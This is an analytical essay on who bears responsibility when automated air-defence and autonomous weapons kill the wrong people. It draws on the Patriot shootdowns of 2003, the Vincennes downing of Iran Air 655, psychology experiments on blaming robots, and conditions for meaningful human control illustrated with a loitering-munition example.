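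Training determines what an operator can be expected to notice. The US Air Force took ten months to train a member of a Predator drone crew, and the Army took three for the same position. The Air Force may have taught more than the crews needed, but someone ought to have checked whether the shorter course left out anything important. The task force also reports that troops often first learned to use autonomous systems in combat. If the battery's instructors never show an operator what a false alarm looks like, she has a better excuse for failing to recognize one.

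Commanders can change the division of work again by using a weapon in a new way. American forces used unmanned systems in ways their engineers had not anticipated, sometimes with great success, as when they armed drones that had carried only cameras. But a system that works well in the conditions its designers expected may fail in others. If a commander moves a battery designed for the open sea to the edge of an airport, the operator now has to distinguish missiles from dozens of airliners. The commander should find out whether she has the time and information for this new task.

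The task force wanted all the services to have a common way for operators to report their experience to the people who design these systems. This would also make it harder for those people to claim ignorance. Suppose crews had reported for months that they had no time to check a second track, and the official in charge of the programme had read the reports but refused to pay for a second operator. He would have known about the danger and had the power to reduce it, while the operator on duty that night had no time to check the track and no say in how many people shared her watch.

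## Patriot and Aegis: tracing responsibility after mistaken shootings

Real crews have made mistakes much like those the air-defence battery's operator might make. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews using Patriot, the US Army's missile-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the US Navy's Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Official inquiries published enough detail to trace most of these mistakes from the sensors to the decision to fire.

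### Why a Patriot crew fired on a Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, the computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including failure to answer an electronic request for identification. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended. The board thought the criteria should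 have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado did not reply because its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of identification. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although the Tornado's equipment might not have replied in either form if it had no power.

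The crew's main job was to watch for ballistic missiles, but their rules of engagement let them fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. Their radar display showed the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them, and they had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

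They also had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, but the term refers to the battery's lack of direct links to its headquarters, not to how much the computer did by itself.

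Three accounts leave it unclear whether the Patriot crew had to approve the launch or only refrain from stopping it. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described automated operations that a human can override. The British summary states that the crew launched the missile. The distinction probably made little difference that night, because the crew were at their posts and believed a missile was coming.

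The task force thought that Patriot suited heavy missile attacks, but its crews faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. In 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. With about 60 batteries in the field, a battery could have observed a friendly flight up to 2.5 million times. One mistake per million observations would then produce two or three mistaken shootings. Patriot did its main job well, succeeding against eight of the nine missiles and probably against the ninth. But its crews also engaged two friendly aircraft, so on these figures almost a fifth of their engagements were mistakes.

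### A missile that wasn't there

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18C on a bombing run near Karbala, as CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported.

This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers "ghost tracks" as an explanation. These were the apparent paths of missiles that did not exist, which the radars' pulses could produce when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft. A December 2004 news story reprinted in the AI Incident Database reports that a military investigation attributed the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries.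 Both explanations could be right if the operators trusted a ghost track. Whether they were careless to do so depends on what their screens showed and how long they had. The task force's public summary leaves out both, and the full report is classified.

### Who decided what

The British board identified decisions rather than people, so the second column of this table gives the group that would normally have made each decision. Every row except the last concerns the Tornado.

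| Decision | Who probably made it | When | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Patriot's developers and the officials who approved the criteria | Before the war | Iraq's missiles were only some of those the criteria covered |
| No fix for the confusion of aircraft with missiles, or for unreliable identification signals | Army and Pentagon procurement officials | In the years before the war | Tests had revealed the first problem and exercises the second |
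| Training to fire early and trust the computer | Army trainers | Before the battery deployed | Tests had shown one way the computer could be wrong |
| Self-defence rules with too few safeguards for friendly aircraft | The commanders who issued them | Before the shooting | A friendly aircraft's identification equipment can fail |
| Operation without full communications equipment | The commanders who deployed the battery | Before the shooting | The crew would see less of the airspace |
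| Operation without the second set of identification codes | The battery and its headquarters | Before the shooting | The codes were missing, though poor links made them hard to obtain |
| A return route that ignored the batteries' firing arcs | Airspace planners | Before the flight | Where the batteries were |
| No cockpit warning for some power failures | Designers of the Tornado's equipment | Years earlier | Which failures would go unnoticed, if they had analysed them |
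| The launch | The battery's crew | In about a minute | The track met the criteria and gave no reply |
| Patriot radars close together (F/A-18) | The commanders who placed them | Before 2 April | Possibly nothing about ghost tracks |

The crew could have held fire, so they met the control condition for blame. But US Central Command's investigators found no negligence by the crew, and as of May 2004 no one had faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair to the crew, because they had little reason to doubt the computer and they followed their rules and training.

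The officials who knew about the test results have more to answer for than the crew, because they had years to act rather than a minute. Ding quotes Paul Scharre, who writes that operational testing had identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody corrected it or included it in operator training. The Defense Science Board's task force was "puzzled" that the familiar weakness in the identification signals had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. The officials may have had good reasons for not acting, such as a more urgent use for the money, but no published inquiry made them give any.

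Ding traces such failures to the way armed forces buy software. Under the waterfall model, officials fix the requirements first, contractors build to them, and soldiers try the result only when it is too late to change much. The Army Research Laboratory began its review by asking whether Patriot operators were alert enough, and ended it by warning against blaming them too much.

Ding goes further and doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much. That is hard to reconcile with the British board's view that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Teaching crews to recognize false alarms would also have cost far less than redesigning the system. But delay is dangerous too, because a crew that waits to confirm that a missile is real may be killed by it.

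### The climbing airliner

Aegis left more of the judgement to people than Patriot did. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. His comments accompany the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which uses the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct the airliner's seven-minute flight.

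On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used, and headed towards the ship. It transmitted a civilian code throughout, but an operator on the *Vincennes* briefly saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and reported an F-14. His equipment did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected, and he had left it set to the area around the airport, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

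The crew then came to believe the supposed fighter was diving at them, but Aegis recorded a steady climb. When the aircraft was 15 nautical miles away, the system recorded its altitude as 11,000 feet, while one operator remembered 7,700. At 10 miles, about where the captain fired, the tapes showed 12,950 feet, while another operator remembered 7,800.

Captain Will Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his air-defence adviser for news of the aircraft. The adviser had asked to engage it at 20 miles, but Rogers held fire. When the aircraft came within 10 miles, he had less than a minute to decide. The adviser told him it was descending and gathering speed, repeating what a junior operator was by then shouting over the internal circuit. A display in front of the adviser would have shown him the true altitude, but he didn't look. The large screens that the senior officers shared could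 not show altitude in real time.

Investigators never settled why the crew got the altitude wrong. Two medical officers suggested that crew members under stress, who already expected an attack, had rejected readings that didn't fit that expectation. Ding puts more weight on the display, which showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of the rate of change.

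A third explanation is that a reassigned track number gave the crew another aircraft's readings. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, which Ding recounts, the computer then changed this to 4131 to match another ship's label, and 4474 passed to an American aircraft far away. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have got the wrong aircraft's readings. The tapes give this some support. Two minutes before the launch, one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots and 11,900 feet. After the shooting, the *Vincennes* reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been flying at about 380. The match could be a coincidence, and the reading of 11,900 feet does not by itself explain a report of 7,800.

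We should ask about the crew's training if stress caused the error, and about the designers if the display or the renumbering did. The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry also disagreed about whether the error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought that the adviser's last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, was not answering the ship's warnings, and was low enough to attack even while climbing. If Crowe was right, Jaffe's indicator might not have saved the airliner.

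The captain of the USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged that the same airliner was no threat, and some of his crew took it for a civilian flight. This shows that the mistake was avoidable, although the comparison is not quite fair to Rogers, since the airliner wasn't flying toward the *Sides* and the *Sides* wasn't in a gunfight.

Rogers turned the firing key himself, but it is still hard to say how much he was to blame. He could have held fire, and the correct altitude was available on his ship, but people he had good reason to trust misinformed him. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computers. Requiring a human to decide therefore does not guarantee a better decision or make it obvious who is responsible.

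### Who answered for the shootings

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. Crist nevertheless issued the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci did so. Crowe argued that the adviser's performance was not culpable. His other reason, that a letter meant to be private could hardly stay private after so much publicity, had no bearing on whether the adviser deserved it.

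Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. The inquiry found that the airport's control tower had not warned the flight, but also that American radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Ding places the *Vincennes* inside Iranian territorial waters, although its crew said in their warnings that it was in international waters. If Ding is right, Crowe's case against Iran is weaker.

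In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $62 million to the families of the Iranians killed, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*. The families received compensation even though no one had accepted blame.

The shootings also prompted proposals for design changes. Crowe wanted the Navy to examine ways of showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which is close to what Jaffe had asked for more than a decade earlier. After the Tornado's loss, the RAF's reviewing commander called for a cockpit warning of every failure of the identification equipment and a check of that equipment after each take-off. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The US military changed Patriot's software and displays, though Ding thinks it did not change its underlying approach to buying software.

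### A gap, many hands, or a failure to ask

The Tornado's loss did not leave the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow feared, because testers had predicted the kind of mistake that killed its crew, and officials could have narrowed the criteria or changed the training. The F/A-18's loss comes closer to such a gap, because ghost tracks were hard to foresee. But commanders had known for more than a week that Patriot crews could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, so they had reason to be more careful even if they did not know about this cause.

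The problem of many hands fits the Tornado shooting better. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". That is true, but several people could still have been at fault, and the statement can easily discourage anyone from looking for them.

The adviser on the *Vincennes* is the clearest example of a known fault that went unpunished. He had the right information in front of him, and it was his job to check it. The time pressure and the shouting largely excuse him, so a mild reprimand was probably about right, but the Pentagon withdrew it.

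The inquiries hardly looked at the people who designed and bought these systems. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page report on the *Vincennes* and none to RCA. He suspects that military boards avoid implicating senior procurement officials. A narrower explanation is that Fogarty was ordered to investigate one day's events. In either case, an inquiry limited to whether the crew followed the rules will not establish whether the people who wrote the rules were careless. From Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, we would expect the crews to take the blame. Investigators did concentrate on the crews, but cleared them and blamed no one else.

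The Patriot and Aegis cases mainly show that nobody examined who was responsible. They don't prove that particular officials deserved blame, because those officials never had to explain themselves.

Secrecy makes errors in assigning responsibility harder to correct. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18F for a threat over the Red Sea and shot it down. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy called the incident preventable. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes the Navy's statement that it had taken "appropriate accountability actions". Outsiders can't judge whether those actions were appropriate without knowing who faced them and why.

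### What these cases can't show about learned systems

People had written down Patriot's criteria for recognizing missiles, so the British board could say that they were too broad. If the system had learned to recognize missiles from examples, the board would have had no list to criticize and would have had to test a copy of the software instead.

The *Vincennes* inquiry had a similar advantage because the tapes recorded altitude, a plain fact that investigators could compare with the crew's testimony to see who was wrong. If the tapes had instead recorded an 80 per cent probability that the aircraft was hostile, investigators could not have determined from that number alone whether the software was at fault or had made a reasonable estimate from misleading signals.

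In both cases people were also watching the track and believed they were under attack. The shootings therefore provide no direct evidence about weapons that choose a target after their operators have lost contact. They also cannot show how often automated weapons make mistakes, because people study these cases for how badly they went.

The policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The argument fits what happened with Patriot but is less convincing for a system that keeps learning after delivery.

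One of Patriot's failures, however, could have happened with any kind of software, including a neural network. Testers found that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles, but the people who could have acted on the finding did not.

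## How a robot's apparent autonomy changes whom people blame

Military officers ran the inquiries into the Patriot and Aegis shootings. Relatives, journalists, voters and other soldiers also form views about who is to blame for such deaths, and these views can affect whom officials investigate. Psychologists have tested whether people judge an accident differently when they learn that the machine involved was autonomous.

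### Autonomous power

In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, the computer scientist Thomas Hellström predicts that people will increasingly blame robots. His argument uses the concept of "autonomous power", the amount and complexity of the actions, interactions and decisions a machine can perform on its own. A landmine is fully autonomous but has little autonomous power, because it has one trigger and can only explode. The Phalanx gun and the Korean sentry gun have more, because they analyse what their sensors detect before they fire.

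Hellström predicts that the more autonomous power a robot has, the more people will tend to hold it morally responsible. He expects the ability to learn to matter most. He thinks most people would say that a cruise missile has no responsibility, but might hesitate if it talked to the commander in flight and suggested a new target.

Hellström could draw on some early civilian experiments. In a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett, 21 per cent of participants held a computer morally responsible for mistakes such as giving patients too much radiation. In 2006 Kim and Hinds asked people about a delivery robot that made errors. People blamed the robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked a human to confirm a step. This supports a link between blame and autonomy, but it doesn't test the rest of Hellström's concept, because the two versions of the robot differed only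 in whether they needed confirmation.

Hellström points out that an officer who gives an order can remain responsible for the result even if the soldier who obeys is also responsible. Similarly, people can blame a robot without excusing the humans involved, though they may not reason this way when they judge an accident.

### Blame for the machine

Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan asked 164 people to divide the blame for workplace failures among a human, a robot and the environment. According to NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, human-operated robots received almost as little blame as the environment, while autonomous robots received almost as much as the human. According to the university's announcement, participants usually blamed the autonomous robot, which is a slightly stronger claim than the one in the researchers' abstract.

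Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, made a smaller change. They wrote 24 short stories about accidents, such as a car factory worker being impaled on a metal rod. Some of the stories that the 145 participants read called the thing that caused the injury an "autonomous robot", and others called it a "machine". Nothing else differed. Participants blamed the robot more than the machine, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment with 143 people, the difference was 0.35 points.

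The participants also credited the robots with more agency, meaning abilities such as planning and self-control, and this partly explained the extra blame. Sparrow argued that we can't hold something responsible unless we can imagine it suffering, but the participants blamed the robots a little more even though they thought neither robots nor machines could feel anything.

### A raid and a war crime

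In their third experiment, Dawtry and Callan gave 282 people one of two descriptions of an armed humanoid robot. The more sophisticated version had better sensors and could do more without human oversight. Participants then read about a raid to capture or kill a terrorist, in which an officer orders a technical operator to send in the robot. The robot fires its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and a girl later dies of her wounds. Participants rated how much blame each party deserved on a scale from 1 to 7.

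| Whom they blamed | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Blame for the robot rose by a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Blame for the officer barely changed, and blame for the operator fell by an amount small enough to be due to chance. The experiment had only enough participants to detect a difference about as large as the one for the robot, so a real but modest fall could have gone undetected. Even the more sophisticated robot scored below the scale's midpoint of 4, so on average people leaned against blaming it.

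This experiment comes close to testing Hellström's prediction. But the two descriptions differed in both the robot's abilities and the amount of human oversight, so we can't tell which of these affected the blame.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs the soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the others that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

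Both groups thought the bombing about equally wrong. Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.6 standard deviations in the United States, 0.8 in Japan and 1.2 in Germany. The AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan. Sparrow expected people to resist the idea of a morally responsible robot, but many of these participants did not.

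They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in each country. The average rating for the general and pilot together did not differ reliably between the two versions, so people seem to have assigned the general the responsibility they withheld from the AI. But they still held him less responsible than they held the human pilot in the other version. Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures for the general.

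The AI's rating was higher here than the robot's in the raid, perhaps because the AI's decision was much clearer. In the raid, nobody knows why the gun fired, so participants could more easily imagine a malfunction or a mistake by the operator.

### Launching a strike or cancelling it

The machine's decision also affects whom people blame. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a military dilemma. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent can either launch a strike on a terrorist and risk a child's life, or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. Participants said whether the decision was wrong and how much blame the decision-maker deserved.

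Participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either choice. People may see a pilot as part of a chain of command, so that launching looks like doing her job and cancelling looks like disobedience, but not judge a drone in this way.

This difference probably doesn't come from a belief that machines should choose differently. Malle and Scheutz (2021) review such research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* and report that people impose the same norms on artificial and human agents when asked how they should decide. If an army replaced its pilots with drones, the public might therefore agree with it about which strikes were right but assign blame for a bad one differently.

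### Whether blame moves or grows

These experiments seem to disagree about how much blame humans receive. In Furlough's study, blame shifted from the human to the robot. In Dawtry and Callan's, blame for the humans stayed about the same, and in Kneer and Christen's, blame for the general rose. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared different things.

In Furlough and colleagues' study, the human operated the non-autonomous robot but only monitored the autonomous one, so the human's job changed along with the robot's. Someone who only monitors a robot usually has less control over it, so it can be reasonable to blame them less. Asking people to divide blame also makes it hard to tell whether they would have blamed the robot without blaming the human less.

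The human in Dawtry and Callan's accident stories had the same job throughout, as a manager directly responsible for employees' safety. Participants in the first experiment blamed the manager just as much whether they read about a "robot" or a "machine". In these stories, the extra blame for the robot did not reduce the blame for people.

Kneer and Christen replaced one of the two people in the story with a machine. This left the general as the only person participants could hold responsible, and his rating went up.

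Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the same pattern in an ordinary office. Across four studies, about 1,800 people were given stories in which a bank employee worked with either an AI or another human, and the team did something harmful, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The stories didn't reveal which team member had caused the harm. Participants held the employee more responsible when the other member was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). The second study suggests this was because people thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague.

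These are not military cases, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance, a step that makes it harder to pick out favourable results. But the explanation fits the findings that people blame a robot more the more autonomous it seems, and that they still tend to regard it as less autonomous than a person.

This suggests that the public's reaction to a mistake involving the air-defence battery would depend on which change the army had made. If the army had given the battery a more sophisticated classifier and left the operator's task alone, people might blame the battery more and the operator about as much as before. If it had changed her role from approving launches to watching them, people might blame her less. If it had replaced her with software, they might blame her commander more.

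The findings are not all consistent. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people in charge escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a human. People may be readier to rate someone as responsible than to punish her.

Some studies of cars also conflict with the result for the AI pilot. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read six stories about crashes and blamed automated drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. Other studies of crashes have found the opposite. People may judge a machine harshly when it fails at routine driving because they expect it to drive well. They may see bombing prisoners as a failure of conscience, and expect a conscience mainly from humans. No experiment described here tests that explanation directly.

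### Designers and the state

The experiments on the raid and the surrendering soldiers did not measure blame for the programmer, the manufacturer or the government, so the evidence about them comes from civilian machines. Dawtry and Callan report a 2016 study of car accidents in which making the vehicle autonomous increased blame most for its manufacturer and the government. A defence ministry that bought an autonomous weapon might therefore attract more blame, but a weapon's manufacturer usually works to a ministry's specification, and the public may never learn who wrote that specification.

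*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* asked people who was responsible when robotic surgery went wrong. When the surgeon made the decisions, 48.9 per cent of answers named the surgeon. When the robot carried out the surgeon's plan and malfunctioned, 63.4 per cent named the manufacturer. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, 39.5 per cent named the surgeon, 25.1 per cent the manufacturer and 21.3 per cent the hospital.

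The manufacturer's share of the blame was highest at the middle level of autonomy, where the story described a malfunction. The type of failure seems to have mattered at least as much as the robot's level of autonomy. People disagreed most about whom to blame when the robot made the decisions. If such a weapon killed the wrong people, the public might agree that somebody was responsible but disagree about who.

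### How responsible people feel

An operator's sense of responsibility may affect how carefully she works. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might be at risk. They made some decisions alone, some with an aggressive AI and some with a conservative one. The AIs' advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI.

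In Nyilasy and colleagues' studies, by contrast, participants who imagined themselves as the bank employee took more responsibility when their colleague was an AI. In the fourth study, they rated their own responsibility at 55.6 out of 100 with an AI colleague and 45.3 with a human one.

Both results could be right. The cadet study compared working with an AI to deciding alone, while the bank study compared an AI colleague to a human one. Perhaps sharing a decision with anyone makes people feel less responsible, but sharing it with a machine has a weaker effect. An experiment could test this by having the same officers decide alone, with a human adviser and with an AI.

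*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* suggests that how responsible people feel depends more on whether they made the decision than on who carries it out. About 40 participants gave orders that affected another person and then rated their responsibility for the outcome. Their average rating was 82 per cent when they commanded a robot and 81 per cent when they commanded a human. It fell to 56 per cent when they were only an intermediary between a commander and a human agent.

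An operator who approves the battery's recommendations has the formal power to decide, but she may come to see herself as passing on the computer's decisions. If so, she might feel much less responsible than the commander who switched the battery on.

Douer and Meyer's formula measures how much an operator affects the outcome, not how responsible she feels. They note that her assigned duties can exceed her influence, for instance if she lacks the authority to do what her role requires. An operator who feels little responsibility may therefore have judged her influence correctly, though that doesn't excuse carelessness.

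### Stories and real deaths

Most of these experiments use short written stories. Participants know only what the researchers tell them, answer within minutes, and have not lost a friend. A real inquiry can last for months and reveal facts that change people's minds, such as a test report that someone ignored. Participants are also unlikely to think of a procurement official when the story mentions only a robot, an operator and an officer.

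The participants are mostly civilians recruited online, who may not know what a technical operator is allowed to refuse or how much a general usually knows about a pilot's mission. Soldiers know the job, which might make them judge the operator more leniently or more harshly. The cadets in the drone task had military training, but the task measured how responsible they felt, not whom they would blame for someone else's mistake. Kneer and Christen point out that the three countries they studied are all rich, industrialized democracies, whereas a weapon's victims may live somewhere very different.

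*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports that earlier research mostly looked at one agent alone or at a human supervising a machine, so little was known about how people divide blame when a human and a machine each act independently. An example would be a soldier and an armed robot attacking the same building from different sides.

### From a tendency to a justification

Johnson objects that Hellström's argument ultimately rests on people's tendency to assign responsibility to robots, not on anything that would justify doing so. Even if everyone blamed an air-defense battery for shooting down an airliner, it would not follow that the battery deserved the blame.

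Hellström concedes much of this. He treats responsibility as something people assign to one another, sets aside the question of what it objectively is, and writes that being inclined to blame robots does not justify blaming them. But he also claims that robots with advanced learning would be more reasonable targets of blame, because they could change their behaviour in response to it. Johnson's objection is strongest against this claim, because correcting a robot is a kind of repair and works whether or not the robot deserves blame.

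The same caution applies to the finding about General Smith. Kneer and Christen expect people who deny that there is a responsibility gap to welcome it. But if the participants were wrong to hold the AI responsible, as most philosophers would say, their opinion of the general can't refute Sparrow either. We need a reason to blame the general more, such as that he could have sent a pilot whose behaviour he understood better.

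Experiments can still help by showing when something irrelevant influences people's judgements. If people had excused the safety manager just because a story used the word "robot", we would have had reason to distrust their leniency. Dawtry and Callan found no sign that the word had this effect.

Designers and institutions also have to plan for people blaming robots, whether or not the blame is justified. Kneer and Christen discuss John Danaher's warning that manufacturers or owners could exploit this tendency. After a mistaken strike, a ministry might emphasize how independently the weapon acted and say little about who chose its target profile.

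People may also take less care if they expect to be able to blame a machine. The Australian Army Research Centre describes this worry about AI that advises soldiers. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* provides some evidence from a task in which people decided how much money to give someone else. Those who involved an AI gave less, and people who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. This doesn't prove that their view of the AI caused them to delegate, since they may have adopted that view afterwards to excuse themselves. An army could reduce the temptation to shift blame by telling commanders before a mission which decisions they will have to explain.

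A robot's design can also influence blame. Hellström reports that people in Kim and Hinds's experiments blamed a robot less when it explained its behaviour. In earlier experiments, he reports, people kept more responsibility for their own work when their robot partner looked less human. He suggests using such findings to control unwanted tendencies to blame robots. That would be sensible if it directed attention to the people who made the relevant choices. But a design that made an operator feel responsible for a launch she had no time to stop would make it easier to blame her unfairly.

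An army might instead announce that commanders will answer for whatever their robots do. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* discusses two of Danaher's doubts about this rule. It may not match what people think a commander deserves, and it is hard to apply where many separate organizations share the work. Kneer and Christen's results partly ease the first doubt, because participants in all three countries held the general responsible for the AI's crime. But the experiment did not compare careful generals with careless ones, so it doesn't show whether people would accept the rule for a general who had taken every precaution.

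## Design requirements and law that keep someone responsible

Holding commanders responsible for their robots is fair only if the commanders have enough control over them. Campaigners and diplomats often call such control "meaningful human control". Devitt objects that "meaningful" is subjective and ambiguous, and notes that some people doubt it adds anything to "control". In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who used the example of the drunk driver, defined the phrase more precisely.

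### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Suppose a learner driver turns right, and her instructor, who has a second set of controls, would have turned the car right if she hadn't. She is still responsible for the turn because she steered for her own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza call this kind of control guidance control. It requires that the process leading to the action be the person's own and that it respond to reasons, so that a good enough reason to do something else would at least sometimes change the result.

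Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both parts to machines. Under their tracking condition, the whole system, including its users and their procedures, must respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under their tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects.

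Having a person press the fire button is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the two conditions. The operator who has 1.7 seconds to check a second track would fire even if the track were an airliner, so the battery and its crew fail the tracking condition for that launch. A weapon that hunts tanks in an empty desert might pass even with nobody watching it.

A weapon that perfectly followed a commander's wish to terrorize a town would still fail the tracking condition, because the condition concerns moral reasons. People disagree about what those reasons are, but the laws of war provide a minimum that most armies say they accept.

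### A loitering munition over a road

A loitering munition is a drone that, like the Harpy, circles until it finds a target, then dives onto it. Not every one-way attack drone does this. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, reports that the US military used a one-way attack drone called LUCAS against Iran in February 2026. It describes LUCAS as navigating autonomously towards a target, which a drone can do even when a person has chosen where it goes.

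Suppose an army wants to send a munition over a country road, where it will use a camera and trained software to search for rocket launchers mounted on lorries.

We can apply the tracking condition by listing the facts that should stop an attack and asking whether each one would stop it. For example, the lorry might be carrying pipes instead of rockets, the launcher's crew might have surrendered, a school bus might have stopped beside the launcher, or a ceasefire might have begun ten minutes earlier. The camera can't detect a ceasefire, though it may be able to detect the bus.

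The army can account for a fact that should stop an attack, such as a crew's surrender, in three ways. A sensor can detect it, a person can check for it, or the army can use the munition only where and when such a fact is very unlikely to arise. The designers should write down which method covers each item on the list. If none covers surrender, the army shouldn't use the munition where crews are likely to surrender. The munition should also abort its attack when fog makes the camera unreliable.

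Limits on area and time do more of this work than they may seem to. In an invented example, there are 2 civilian lorries in every 100 square kilometres when the search begins, and 3 more arrive every hour. The software mistakes 5 per cent of them for launchers. If the munition searches *A* square kilometres for *T* hours, the expected number of false matches is:

0.05 × *A* × (0.02 + 0.03*T*)

| Search | Civilian lorries examined | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
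|---|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometres for 2 hours | 8 | 0.4 | 33 per cent |
| 20 square kilometres for half an hour | 0.7 | 0.035 | 3 per cent |

The last column assumes that the munition searches for the whole period and that its mistakes are independent. The commander's limits make a false match about eleven times less likely without changing the camera or the software, but she may miss a launcher parked just outside the smaller area. To weigh these risks, she needs the testers' 5 per cent figure and her own scouts' traffic figures. The munition has to enforce her limits by itself, with a timer and a map that still work if an enemy jams its radio, and disarm when the time runs out.

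Logs are harder to keep for this weapon than for a gun, because the munition destroys its memory on impact. Its ground station should keep an exact copy of the software and record the limits, the launch time and the name of the officer who approved them. Whenever it has a link, the munition should send back the picture that triggered its dive. It should also report the attacks it called off, since these can help testers find mistakes before anyone dies.

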